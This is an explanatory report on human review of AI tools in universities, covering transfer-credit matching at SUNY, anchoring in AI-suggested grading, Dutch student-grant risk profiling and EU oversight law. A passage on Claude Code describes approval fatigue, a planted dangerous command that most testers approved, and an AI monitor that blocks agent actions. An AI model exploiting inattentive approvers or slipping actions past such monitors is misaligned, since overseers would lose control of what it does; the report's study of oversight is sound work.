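In its report from Instructure's 2026 conference, ListEdTech described an agent that could reorganise modules across 50 courses at once. Instructure paid for the report author's travel. Earlier that year, the company had listed complex bulk work among the things the agent could not yet do. The report does not mention how users approve such large jobs.

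The agent cannot change grades directly, but it can affect them by managing due dates and extensions. In a course that deducts marks automatically for lateness, a wrong date could lower a student's grade without anyone editing it. Instructure chose to block grade changes, and a later update could allow them. The university would not have to grant any new access, because the agent works with its user's permissions and most teachers can already change grades. Instructure says it will announce new capabilities in its release notes, so someone at the university would have to read them to find out.

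## Transfer credit at the State University of New York: AI suggests and staff decide

Articulation is a university's decision to count a course from another institution as one of its own. A student who passed statistics at a community college can then skip the university's version and take the next course. The university can apply the same decision to everyone who later transfers with that course, so a wrong match can affect many students, whereas a lecturer who approves a wrong mark affects only one.

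The State University of New York (SUNY) has 64 campuses, and more than 45% of its bachelor's graduates began as transfer students. In *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption*, Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos (2026) used SUNY's records to build a tool that only suggests course matches for staff and faculty to approve.

### Why reviewing by hand is slow

The sending college normally chooses the courses it wants recognised and supplies documents about their content. People at the receiving institution compare those courses with their own and accept, modify or refuse the request. Kwak and colleagues cite an estimate that redoing this work between California's 115 community colleges and the nine University of California campuses would take at least 63 million comparisons. At five minutes each, that is more than five million hours. Catalogues also change, so some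 of the work would be out of date before anyone finished it.

A 2017 federal report cited in the study found that students lose 43% of their credits on average when they transfer. SUNY accepts 64–67% of credits, compared with 56–60% nationally, and wants to reach 80%. In some states, losing more than seven credits cancels the savings from starting at a community college. Some of these losses are justified because the new university may have no equivalent course, but others happen because nobody has compared the two courses.

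### What reviewers accepted

The researchers started with SBERT, a language model that turns texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program made a vector from each course's title and catalogue description, then suggested the courses at the receiving institution with the closest vectors. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

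They then asked 41 articulation staff in New York to imagine that an AI had recommended these matches. Each person saw ten courses from Laney College in California, with seven suggested matches at UC Berkeley for each, and could choose one or say none was suitable. In a second survey, 19 SUNY faculty members did the same for eight courses each, with suggested matches from their own institutions.

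Staff chose a match for 63% of the courses and faculty for 59%. The study's adoption rate is the average of the two, 61%. But anyone who chose a match passed over the other six suggestions, so participants accepted only about 9% of all the suggestions they saw.

They complained mainly that the tool relied on shared words. It had matched Topics in Algebra with Elements of Algebra, which may cover quite different material, and a broad course on Asian-American communities with one on South Asian Americans. One faculty member would not trust the tool's confidence percentage, or a less experienced colleague's decision based on it.

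### Treating each college as a language

To fix this, the researchers borrowed a method from machine translation. Two colleges may describe the same course in different terms, much as two languages have different words for the same thing. The new method learns a matrix for each college, which works roughly like a rotation of that college's vectors. For a course at college *i*, it predicts where the matching course at college *j* should be:

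predicted position = xᵢ Mᵢ Mⱼᵀ

Here xᵢ is the course's vector. Mᵢ moves it into a space that all the colleges share, and Mⱼᵀ, which reverses college *j*'s own matrix, moves it into college *j*'s space. During training, the program adjusts the matrices to bring its predictions as close as possible to the courses that people have approved as matches. The program then suggests the course nearest to the predicted position.

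For example, the catalogue says little about SUNY Cortland's internship courses beyond the word "Internship" and a department code, so the language model had grouped 11 of them together although they came from different subjects. The new method moved each one closer to other courses in its own subject.

The data came from 52 campuses and included 120,749 courses and 156,968 approved pairs. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, trained the program on the rest and checked whether it found the hidden ones. Their best version combined a newer language model from OpenAI with data on the order in which students had taken courses.

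| Method | Approved match ranked first | Approved match in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 13.9% | 35.6% |
| SBERT, as in the surveys | 41.3% | 71.3% |
| Best new version | 76.4% | 92.8% |

This is a large improvement. But the table shows recall, the share of known matches that a tool finds. Every course in the test had a match, so the results don't show how often the tool suggests a match for a course that has none.

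### Where the 12-fold increase comes from

To decide when a pair was similar enough to suggest, the researchers compared approved pairs with random pairs of courses at the same level. Approved pairs had an average similarity of 0.869 and random pairs 0.321. They set the threshold at 0.547, which best separated the two groups.

A random pair might be ceramics and calculus, which are easy to tell apart. Courses like the two in algebra are harder to tell apart, and the threshold was not tuned on pairs that reviewers had considered and refused. The threshold is also closer to the average for random pairs than to the average for approved ones, so some suggestions will be much weaker than a typical approved match.

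With this threshold, the program found nearly 2.8 million pairs that SUNY had not approved.

| Direction of transfer | Approved pairs | New suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year to four-year | 58,961 | 324,431 |
| Four-year to four-year | 53,667 | 1,305,605 |
| Four-year to two-year | 25,571 | 912,164 |
| Two-year to two-year | 18,769 | 245,326 |

Kwak and colleagues assume that reviewers would accept 61% of the new pairs, or about 1.7 million, and project a 12-fold increase in opportunities to transfer credit. That total includes the pairs SUNY already had, and the new ones alone would be about 10.9 times the existing number. Only 12% of the suggestions run from two-year to four-year colleges, the most common route to a bachelor's degree, and students may never use many of the others.

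The 61% is also uncertain because it came from lists of seven suggestions by the older model, whereas the new pairs have one suggestion per course. The new version's first choice finds known matches slightly more often than SBERT's first five, so 61% may be a reasonable guess, and the study calls its projection conservative. But it also acknowledges that people may be stricter when their decisions affect real students. SUNY's data lists only approved pairs, so some of the "new" ones may be matches that staff have already rejected.

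An independent test would be useful because colleges are already trying a related product. GovTech reports that about 120 campuses are piloting CourseWise, an AI tool for comparing courses. NASH, the association of university systems that runs the pilot, is working with a Berkeley laboratory and its spinoff company, according to its *Transforming Transfer Pathways Through Artificial Intelligence*. The study's researchers are also at Berkeley. One of them, Zachary Pardos, discussed the pilot at the registrars' annual meeting, as Walden (2025) reported in *Reimagining Transfer with an AI-Powered Pilot*.

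### One approval, many students

Suppose the tool wrongly matches Topics in Algebra with Elements of Algebra. If the reviewer reads both syllabuses and rejects the match, she loses 20 minutes. If she approves it, the match becomes a rule, and if 40 students a year transfer with the course, 200 will have used the rule after five years. Some of them will start the next course without the algebra they need, and their lecturers may think they are weak students. If the department later withdraws the rule, it must decide what to do about the credit it has already given.

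Careful review is therefore worth the time here. An hour spent on a rule that applies to 200 students takes 18 seconds per student, much less than marking an essay. But the reviewer needs the syllabus, and perhaps the textbook and sample assignments. If she sees only titles and catalogue descriptions, she has the same information the program used, and the same wording is likely to mislead her.

A wrong refusal also lasts, so every later student with that course may have to repeat it. Kwak and colleagues note that experts tend to discount advice more heavily when it comes from an algorithm. A short written reason for each refusal would let the department reconsider when either course changes.

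### Matches the tool never suggests

Reviewers can refuse the tool's bad suggestions, but they can't correct its errors of omission, because they can't approve a good match it hasn't shown them. Even with the best version of the SUNY tool, 7.2% of known matches fell outside the top five suggestions, which would be about 11,300 of SUNY's approved pairs. When this happens, the reviewer sees five unsuitable courses and correctly refuses them all, so the log shows no mistake even though a student has to repeat a course.

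The surveys have the same limitation. When participants rejected all seven suggestions, the adoption rate doesn't show whether there was no suitable course or SBERT failed to find one.

The override rate doesn't measure how many good matches a tool finds. Suppose one tool suggests 100 matches and reviewers refuse 40, while a more cautious tool suggests 20 and reviewers refuse one. The second tool has an override rate of 5%, compared with 40% for the first, but it has found only 19 good matches, compared with 60.

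Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the decision before the reviewer sees anything. *Automating Transfer Credit Assessment in Student Mobility* (2021) describes an earlier tool that compares learning outcomes, the things each course is supposed to teach. The institution explicitly sets how similar two outcomes must be and how many must match. If the receiving course has eight outcomes, a course that matches six of them passes when the institution requires six but fails when it requires seven. The academics responsible for the course should set these requirements, because they determine how lenient the university is.

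Hiding known matches, as the SUNY researchers did, is a good first test for missed matches. But people had already found those matches, and the ones they overlooked may be harder for software too. A university could also have staff search the catalogue for matches to a random sample of courses, without seeing the tool's suggestions. Student petitions can reveal other omissions, since a student who has taken both courses may know that they overlap.

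*Measures of Articulation Coverage and Credit Granting*, which also uses SUNY data, proposes counting "extra equivalencies", which are credits that institutions award without a formal agreement. Each one may indicate a missing rule, because someone already thought the course deserved credit.

Some colleges will have more omissions than others. The new method learns from approved pairs, so it is impractical for an institution that has none. Students there may need the most help, and a tool that works well elsewhere could leave them further behind.

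### What the accreditors endorsed

American universities need accreditation for their students to receive federal financial aid, so a registrar might worry that an accreditor would object to AI in credit decisions. On 6 October 2025, the Council of Regional Accrediting Commissions (C-RAC) said in a statement that AI in learning evaluation "does not conflict with accreditation standards, policies or practices". The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), a council member, quotes this passage in its announcement *Accreditors Back Use of AI in Credit Transfer Evaluations*. MSCHE's *C-RAC Releases Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) has a longer extract, which adds that accreditation is "never a reason to not implement" such technology.

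The decision stays with each institution. Palmer (2025), in *Accreditors Encourage AI Use to Boost Credit Transfer Process*, reported that the statement is not a mandate, though the council's seven agencies oversaw about 3,000 institutions. C-RAC supports AI that is "transparent, accountable, and unbiased". These conditions are sensible but broad. A system could count as accountable if faculty approve every match, or if a named official answers for matches that software approves. The endorsement therefore does not give a university permission to remove the approval step, and a university that wanted to remove it would still have to justify doing so.

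The council has since changed its name to the Council of Recognized Accrediting Commissions and lost members. Quinn (2026) reported in *Another Member of Former Regional Accreditors’ Group Leaves* that the Middle States Commission, which published the longer extract, was the second to leave in two months. A university that wants to rely on the statement should therefore ask its own accreditor whether it still holds that view.

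### When software can grant the credit

The case for granting credit automatically is strong when staff have already approved the match. If the university has agreed that a statistics course is equivalent to its own, a clerk who approves it again for each student adds delay and may forget or misapply the rule. The SUNY study of coverage also measures "unused equivalencies", approved matches that institutions did not apply to a student's credit. Automatic approval would prevent many of these losses. Like the hold for an unpaid balance, it applies a rule that people have tested and can explain.

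The City University of New York already has a broader rule, which guarantees that its courses will transfer between its campuses as at least elective credit, according to Ithaka S+R's *Academic Momentum and Credit Mobility*. Nobody has to judge each course to grant that minimum. The rule doesn't guarantee that a course will meet a requirement for the student's major, and an elective credit may not bring her any closer to graduating.

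Automatic approval should cover only the exact match that staff approved. If course A counts as B, and B counts as C at a third college, A may still differ too much from C. Approval should also apply in only one direction, since a demanding university course may cover everything in a community college course and more. Each rule should record its date and the version of both courses, so that staff review it again when a syllabus changes. Whether a fixed script or an agent posts the credit, the software should pass the transcript to a person if it cannot identify the course or grade with certainty.

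Vendors and universities may describe much more than this as automation. EDUCAUSE's *Accelerating Transfer Success* (2026), the notice for a University of Louisville conference session, advertises a process that reads transcripts, maps courses and checks degree requirements. It says the process cut transfer admissions "from weeks to minutes". Mapping could mean looking up approved matches or creating new ones, and creating new ones needs much closer review.

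For new matches, Kwak and colleagues suggest that faculty audit a sample of the program's predictions instead of approving every pair. Reviewing all 2.8 million suggestions at five minutes each would take about 232,000 hours. But if reviewers would accept only 61% of them, as the study assumes, automatic approval would create nearly 1.1 million rules that reviewers would have refused. Auditing a sample would leave most of those errors in place, as with the 10% check in Massachusetts.

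SUNY can help most students without reviewing every suggestion. It could start with the matches from two-year to four-year colleges, rank them by how many students transfer with each course, and have faculty approve the most used ones first. A rare match can wait until a student needs it, as long as someone then reviews it before she has to register for her next courses.

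## Whether reviewers catch AI errors

SUNY's faculty, Melbourne's lecturers and ACU's integrity officers have to notice when software is wrong. Automation bias makes that harder, and so does anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A lecturer who would have given an essay 70 may give it 65 after the software suggests 58, and still believe she used her own judgement.

### A wrong mark shown to 1,339 teachers

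Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 working teachers in Greece would catch errors in a suggested mark. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in her own subject, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The suggested mark was always 5. The researchers told some teachers that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked each teacher for her own mark.

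A teacher who accepted the 5 would be off by three points. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the correct mark.

| Correct mark | Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label made teachers less likely to correct it. The gap between the two labels was 0.2 points in the raw averages and 0.3 after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, which is 22% of the error under the "colleague" label. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

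The teachers' errors were large under both labels, which is more worrying than the difference between the labels. If their mistakes were all in the direction of the suggested mark, a student who deserved 8 got about 6.4 from teachers who thought an AI had marked her work and 6.6 from those who thought a colleague had. Both groups removed only about half of the three-point error in the suggested mark, even though they had the correct answers in front of them.

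The suggested 5 may not explain all of this. Every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show what grades they would have given without one, and some may dislike giving anyone a 2. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, the registered plan for another survey experiment with schoolteachers, includes a group that sees no AI suggestion. It also varies the accuracy of the suggestions, which would show whether teachers reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

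The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give a university no reason to assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague but still deferred to its harsh marks.

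The researchers' explanation is that a harsh AI seemed more competent. This is hard to accept as it stands, because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying their marks.

Real marking has no answer list, which should make errors harder to catch. But a teacher marking her own class knows the students and has to face them afterwards, whereas these teachers were completing a survey in return for a €0.50 charity donation.

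### What weakens the pull of a suggestion

The Greek experiment did not test any remedies. Its recommendations include training and clearer explanations from the software, but older research gives reason to doubt both. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion has had better results.

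Evidence on simple warnings comes from outside education. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told some participants in a classification task that the AI could make mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of them reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those not warned, and the warning also reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. Warnings are easy to add and worth using. But most people noticed errors without one, and noticing that a tool makes some mistakes is easier than finding a specific error in the output under review.

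### Trials with better results

Some trials in real courses are more encouraging. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes FeedbackWriter, a tool that suggests essay comments for teaching assistants to keep, edit or discard. In a randomised trial with 354 students, those who received this feedback revised their essays better than those who received feedback from people alone, a gain comparable to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The assistants agreed with 88% of the judgements the AI made using the marking rubric, so they were not accepting everything. The trial is good evidence that teaching assistants and the tool together produce useful feedback, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many of the accepted judgements were right.

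Vanhoyweghen (2026) reports that a system combining AI grading with human review substantially reduced workload, and that the review effectively contained the model's occasional errors. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a school pilot near Seattle in which teachers edited the AI's comments and did not treat its marks as final. The teachers were volunteers, and some did not complete the final survey. Volunteers trying a tool for a study may also review its output more carefully than they would after using it for years.

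Deferring to software can also improve decisions. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each required, with help from a model that was right 95% of the time. They tended to follow it and became more accurate. A teacher who would get 80% right alone should usually accept such a tool's answer, unless she has a specific reason to think it is wrong.

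Reviewers can also give software too little weight. No comparable experiment seems to exist in education, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by AI.

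Even when human review works well, using AI may not save time. Jisc, which supports technology in UK colleges and universities, began a year-long trial of AI marking in 2025, according to Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026). Participating institutions had to have a person oversee all AI marking and feedback. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reports that this was more complicated than expected and might not save staff time in the long run. By contrast, *AI augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* found that an AI agent reduced the time assessors spent on trainee teachers' portfolios. The researchers had built that agent around the way the assessors already worked, which few universities do when they buy a product.

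### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 suggestions and 300 of them (3%) are wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of these errors, 120 remain. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,700 correct suggestions, they add 97 new errors, bringing the total to 217. Review therefore reduces the number of errors by only 83, even though reviewers corrected 180.

The result depends heavily on how good the tool is. The table keeps the same reviewers and changes only the tool.

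| Wrong suggestions out of 10,000 | Left after review | Added by reviewers | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 300 | 120 | 97 | 217 |
| 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 |

In the last row, review increases the number of errors from 100 to 139. The reviewers are as accurate as before, but they have fewer errors to find and more correct suggestions to change wrongly. Review would also increase the number of errors in the middle row if reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the correct suggestions instead of 1%. They would add 194 errors, bringing the final total to 314.

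A university can still have good reason to review the output of an accurate tool. The table counts every error equally, and reviewers may be much better at spotting a zero that should be a six than a 61 that should be a 63. Correcting one wrong expulsion is worth adding many small errors in marks. A student may also be entitled to a person's judgement even if it is no more accurate. But the table shows that a university needs to know how often its reviewers change correct suggestions to wrong ones, which it can't learn by counting the mistakes they fix.

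### Approval fatigue

An agent may ask for approval many times an hour, and people may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code is an agent that writes software and, in its manual mode, asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. The figures on approval fatigue concern programmers, and no comparable figures seem to exist for staff who approve changes to student records.

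According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. A test with a planted error is more informative. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

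If the reviewers in the example above caught only 13.6% of the 300 wrong suggestions, they would leave 259 errors and add 97. The total would be 356 errors, compared with 300 without review.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have caught 943. This is a strong result for automated checking, but Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The announcement leaves out how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same test, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

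Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual requests. This somewhat supports Instructure's idea of letting teachers approve the Canvas agent's whole plan at once. But users may have rejected some plans because they wanted something else, not because they caught an error.

Universities can also give reviewers fewer routine requests. If a registrar's clerk has to approve 200 address changes in a morning, she may well approve the one grade change among them without checking it. It would be safer to apply a fixed rule to the address changes and send grade changes to a separate queue.

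### Home visits to Dutch students

Reviewers can also do their part carefully in a process that is unfair from the start. In the Netherlands, students who lived away from their parents could receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple formula that gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

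DUO's staff used the formula's risk categories and a set of instructions to choose students for investigation, which could include a home visit. The formula itself did not take away anyone's grant, so it was much closer to a draft-only tool than to an agent.

Journalists discovered the problem by asking lawyers about their clients. The lawyers had helped 376 students in disputes with DUO over the grant, and 367 of them (97.6%) had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, an NGO that DUO then hired to look for bias. That share is hard to dismiss, even though people who find a lawyer are not a random sample.

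A later analysis by Holstege and colleagues supported the suspicion. They used software to group students from 2014 by how the formula treated them. In one group, the formula rated 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% of the group had a non-European migration background. In another, it rated only 3% as high risk, and an estimated 10% had such a background. The formula did not use ethnicity, but its criteria included vocational education and living close to one's parents. Both are more common among students with a non-European migration background, so they acted as proxies for it.

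Under European law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Preventing grant misuse is a legitimate aim, and an audit found that students living nearer their parents were more likely to misuse the grant. But PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO gave some students higher scores without proper justification and failed to evaluate how the formula worked. The education minister concluded that it had led to indirect discrimination. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

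The staff did not correct the imbalance and seem to have added to it. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports official statistics showing that even among students with a low risk of fraud, those of non-European descent received more visits than others. Staff also chose students who lived within two kilometres of their parents more often than the risk scores alone suggested, perhaps because of the manual selection criteria. The figures do not show whether anyone intended to discriminate. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), by a government commission on discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), warns that agencies often treat profiling as a technical choice, although its effects on people can be large.

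### Why checking the selected cases cannot correct the selection

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 students, and 5% of each group misuse the grant. Inspectors use a risk profile to select 400 students from group A and 40 from group B. If the profile is no better than chance within each group, they find 20 cases of misuse in A and two in B.

Even if the inspectors judge every case correctly, the result is unfair. They visit 380 honest students at home in group A, compared with 38 in group B. Clearing a student afterward doesn't undo this, because the visit itself is part of the harm. In group B, 48 students misuse the grant and nobody checks them.

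The results also make the profile look justified. Someone who compares the 20 cases in group A with the two in the other group may conclude that misuse is ten times as common in group A. Dividing cases by visits corrects this, giving 5% for both groups, but only because this profile chose students at random within each group. A real profile selects students who differ from their classmates in other ways, so the misuse rate among those visited may be a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

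DUO had this problem on a large scale. The data for 2014 and 2019 covered 298,882 students, but the true outcome was known only for the 3,179 (about 1%) whose cases staff had reviewed by hand. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared how often the formula rated different groups as high risk, and did not test how often it was right.

To learn whether a profile selects the right people, an agency has to check some students at random, including those with low scores. A university that uses a detector to choose essays for investigation would also have to check a random sample of essays that the detector did not flag. Random checks put some honest students under scrutiny without cause, so they should be few and as light as possible.

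### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised the discretion of the person using the tool, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

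Green first objects that these policies assume people can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Most of the research he reviews finds that people can't do this reliably. They accept wrong suggestions and override right ones. American judges, for example, often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and some studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

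His second objection is that if review doesn't work but everyone believes it does, agencies will adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected, and the people using those tools will be blamed for the tools' errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work and said that the software had not failed. Green puts more of the responsibility on the people who chose the software. At a university, the equivalent would be to discipline the clerk who approved a wrong record change, but not ask who bought the tool or assigned her 300 approvals a day.

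Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. Under his proposal, the public should be able to review and reject the justification. If a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

His evidence may apply less to education, because much of it comes from courts and policing, where the software often predicts what someone will do and nobody can check the prediction at the time. A lecturer can check a grade by reading the essay, so she should be a better reviewer than a judge with a risk score. However, the Greek teachers had an answer list and still left about half of the error uncorrected.

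Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania that found staff could override many of its errors, and he says that how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question. The Michigan trial suggests that, at least for feedback on essays, people working with software can do better than people alone.

If a university is going to use the tool anyway, imperfect review is better than none, since 217 errors are fewer than 300. But if staff working without the tool would have made only 150 errors, adopting it with review adds 67. Green's point is that the promise of review can make a worse process look acceptable. To answer him, a university has to measure how well its reviewers work and compare the reviewed tool with the process it replaces.

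### How an institution can test its reviewers

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant some, as the Claude Code test did. A university could put 50 wrong suggestions into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch. If they catch 45, the observed rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Among 300 real errors, reviewers would miss 66 at the low end of that range and nine at the high end. If they caught 450 out of 500, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

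A high score on planted errors can mislead if they are easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers who catch an essay with no mark may still miss one marked eight points too low. It is better to plant mistakes the tool has actually made, including marks that are too harsh and marks that are too generous, and to place some late in a session. Reviewers may also read more carefully than usual if they know a test is running that week. The university should tell them that such tests happen, without saying when, and use copies of old work so that no planted mark can reach a student's record.

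To measure how often reviewers spoil correct suggestions, the university has to include suggestions it knows are right and count how many the reviewers change, because planted errors don't measure this.

Override rates are easier to collect because software can record them automatically, but they don't show whether the changes were correct. In the example with 300 wrong suggestions, reviewers changed 2.8% of all suggestions, or 277, and 97 of those changes were mistakes. Another team might change the same number and get nearly all of them right. If a manager treats a low rate as a sign of carelessness, reviewers can raise it by changing marks by a point. The rate is most useful alongside an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. For example, if the tool is wrong 3% of the time and reviewers change only 0.2% of its suggestions, they can't be catching more than one error in 15.

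Time per case is most useful for finding reviews that cannot have been thorough. Nobody can read a 1,500-word essay in 20 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a thorough review, because the reviewer may have left the page open while she had lunch. An average can hide rushed reviews if she spends ten minutes on some essays and five seconds on the rest. A short time may be enough for a simple task, such as checking that a form has a signature.

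A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's is less likely to anchor on it, and the university can see how far she moves towards it. Suppose she gives an essay 66, sees the AI's 58 and settles on 60. That change alone doesn't show anchoring, since the AI may have pointed out a real weakness. If she moves most of the way to the AI's mark on essay after essay, someone should reread a few of them. A reviewer in a hurry can defeat the method by first entering 60 for every essay. Because marking first saves less time, a university might use the method for only a sample of the work.

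In a blind second reading, another person marks the work without seeing the AI's suggestion or the first reviewer's mark. This gives the best estimate of how often the final marks are wrong, if the university chooses the work at random. But, as with the Texas rescoring, not every disagreement is an error, and two markers can agree on a wrong mark.

Giving the second reading to another AI does not avoid the problem, because AI graders have a similar weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that marked answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models saw a low earlier score that had been chosen at random. The paper found that such scores made the models' marks less independent. A second AI should therefore also mark without seeing the first score. Averaging several marks from the same model is not a substitute for a second reading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026)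 found that it made marks more stable but no more accurate. Two models that agreed equally well with people about the ranking of essays could still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

That study also tested a check similar to the one suggested earlier for Canvas updates. Rerunning the same 20 essays through a grading model detected four of five shifts in its scores. The check can show whether the tool has changed, but not whether anyone reads the essays before approving the marks.

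## Laws that require human oversight of education decisions in the EU and the United States

Suppose a university receives 6,000 applications for 1,000 places. Software scores each applicant from the transcript and personal statement and ranks them, and an admissions officer makes every decision. At 20 minutes a file, reading them all would take her 2,000 hours, about a year's work. She has 500 hours, so she reads the 1,500 highest-ranked applications and formally rejects the other 4,500 applicants without anyone having read theirs.

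Whether the law covers this tool depends on where the university is. The EU classifies the software by its intended purpose, so it matters little that an officer has the final say. In California, coverage depends on what the officer does with the score, and in Colorado, on how much the score affects the result. US federal law has no general rule for such tools, but it requires people to make some other education decisions.

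### Four education uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places its most demanding duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists them by area, and point 3 covers education. According to the official consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, from a legal reference site for educational technology, it covers systems intended to:

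- determine access or admission to educational institutions, or assign people to them;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assess the level of education a person should receive or will be able to access;
- monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

The ranking tool falls under the first use. The European Commission gives a closely matching example: automated systems that evaluate applications, transcripts and test scores to determine whether someone is eligible for admission. Essay-marking software falls under the second use.

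Whether a system is on the list depends on its purpose, not on whether it acts alone, so some tools that can harm students are harder to classify. The detector at Australian Catholic University examined coursework, and a university in Europe could argue that an essay written at home over three weeks is not a test. SUNY's transfer-credit tool compares courses and does not evaluate individual students. An agent that mistakenly drops a student from a class while tidying enrolment records may also fall outside the four uses.

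The Act also covers only AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people have written. Ofqual's 2020 calculation might therefore have fallen outside the Act.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Having a teacher check each result does not make a prohibited use lawful.

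### When a tool "only drafts"

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. The Act's preamble gives examples of each:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate applications |
| It improves work a person has already finished | Polishing the language of a written document |
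| It detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking a teacher's finished grades against her usual pattern |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating or indexing documents |

The ranking determined which applications the officer read, so it materially influenced the outcome for the applicant in 4,200th place. This is true even if a vendor describes the ranking as preparatory because the officer makes the final decision.

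The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as predicted performance or behaviour. Scoring applicants by how well they are likely to do at university is profiling. The tool would therefore remain high-risk even if the officer read all 6,000 files and gave the score little weight.

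It is less clear whether marking essays counts as profiling. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, in a case about an Irish accountancy exam, that a candidate's written answers are personal data. Software that grades those answers evaluates the candidate's performance, which sounds like profiling, but one could argue that it judges a single piece of work and not the person. A cautious university would assume that the exemption is unavailable. Even if marking is not profiling, it would be hard to show that a tool that suggests marks has no material influence.

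The claim that a tool "only drafts" is therefore sound for a tool that translates a transcript. It is much weaker for a tool that drafts a judgement about the student, because that tool gives the reviewer a conclusion to accept, even though a person may approve the output in both cases.

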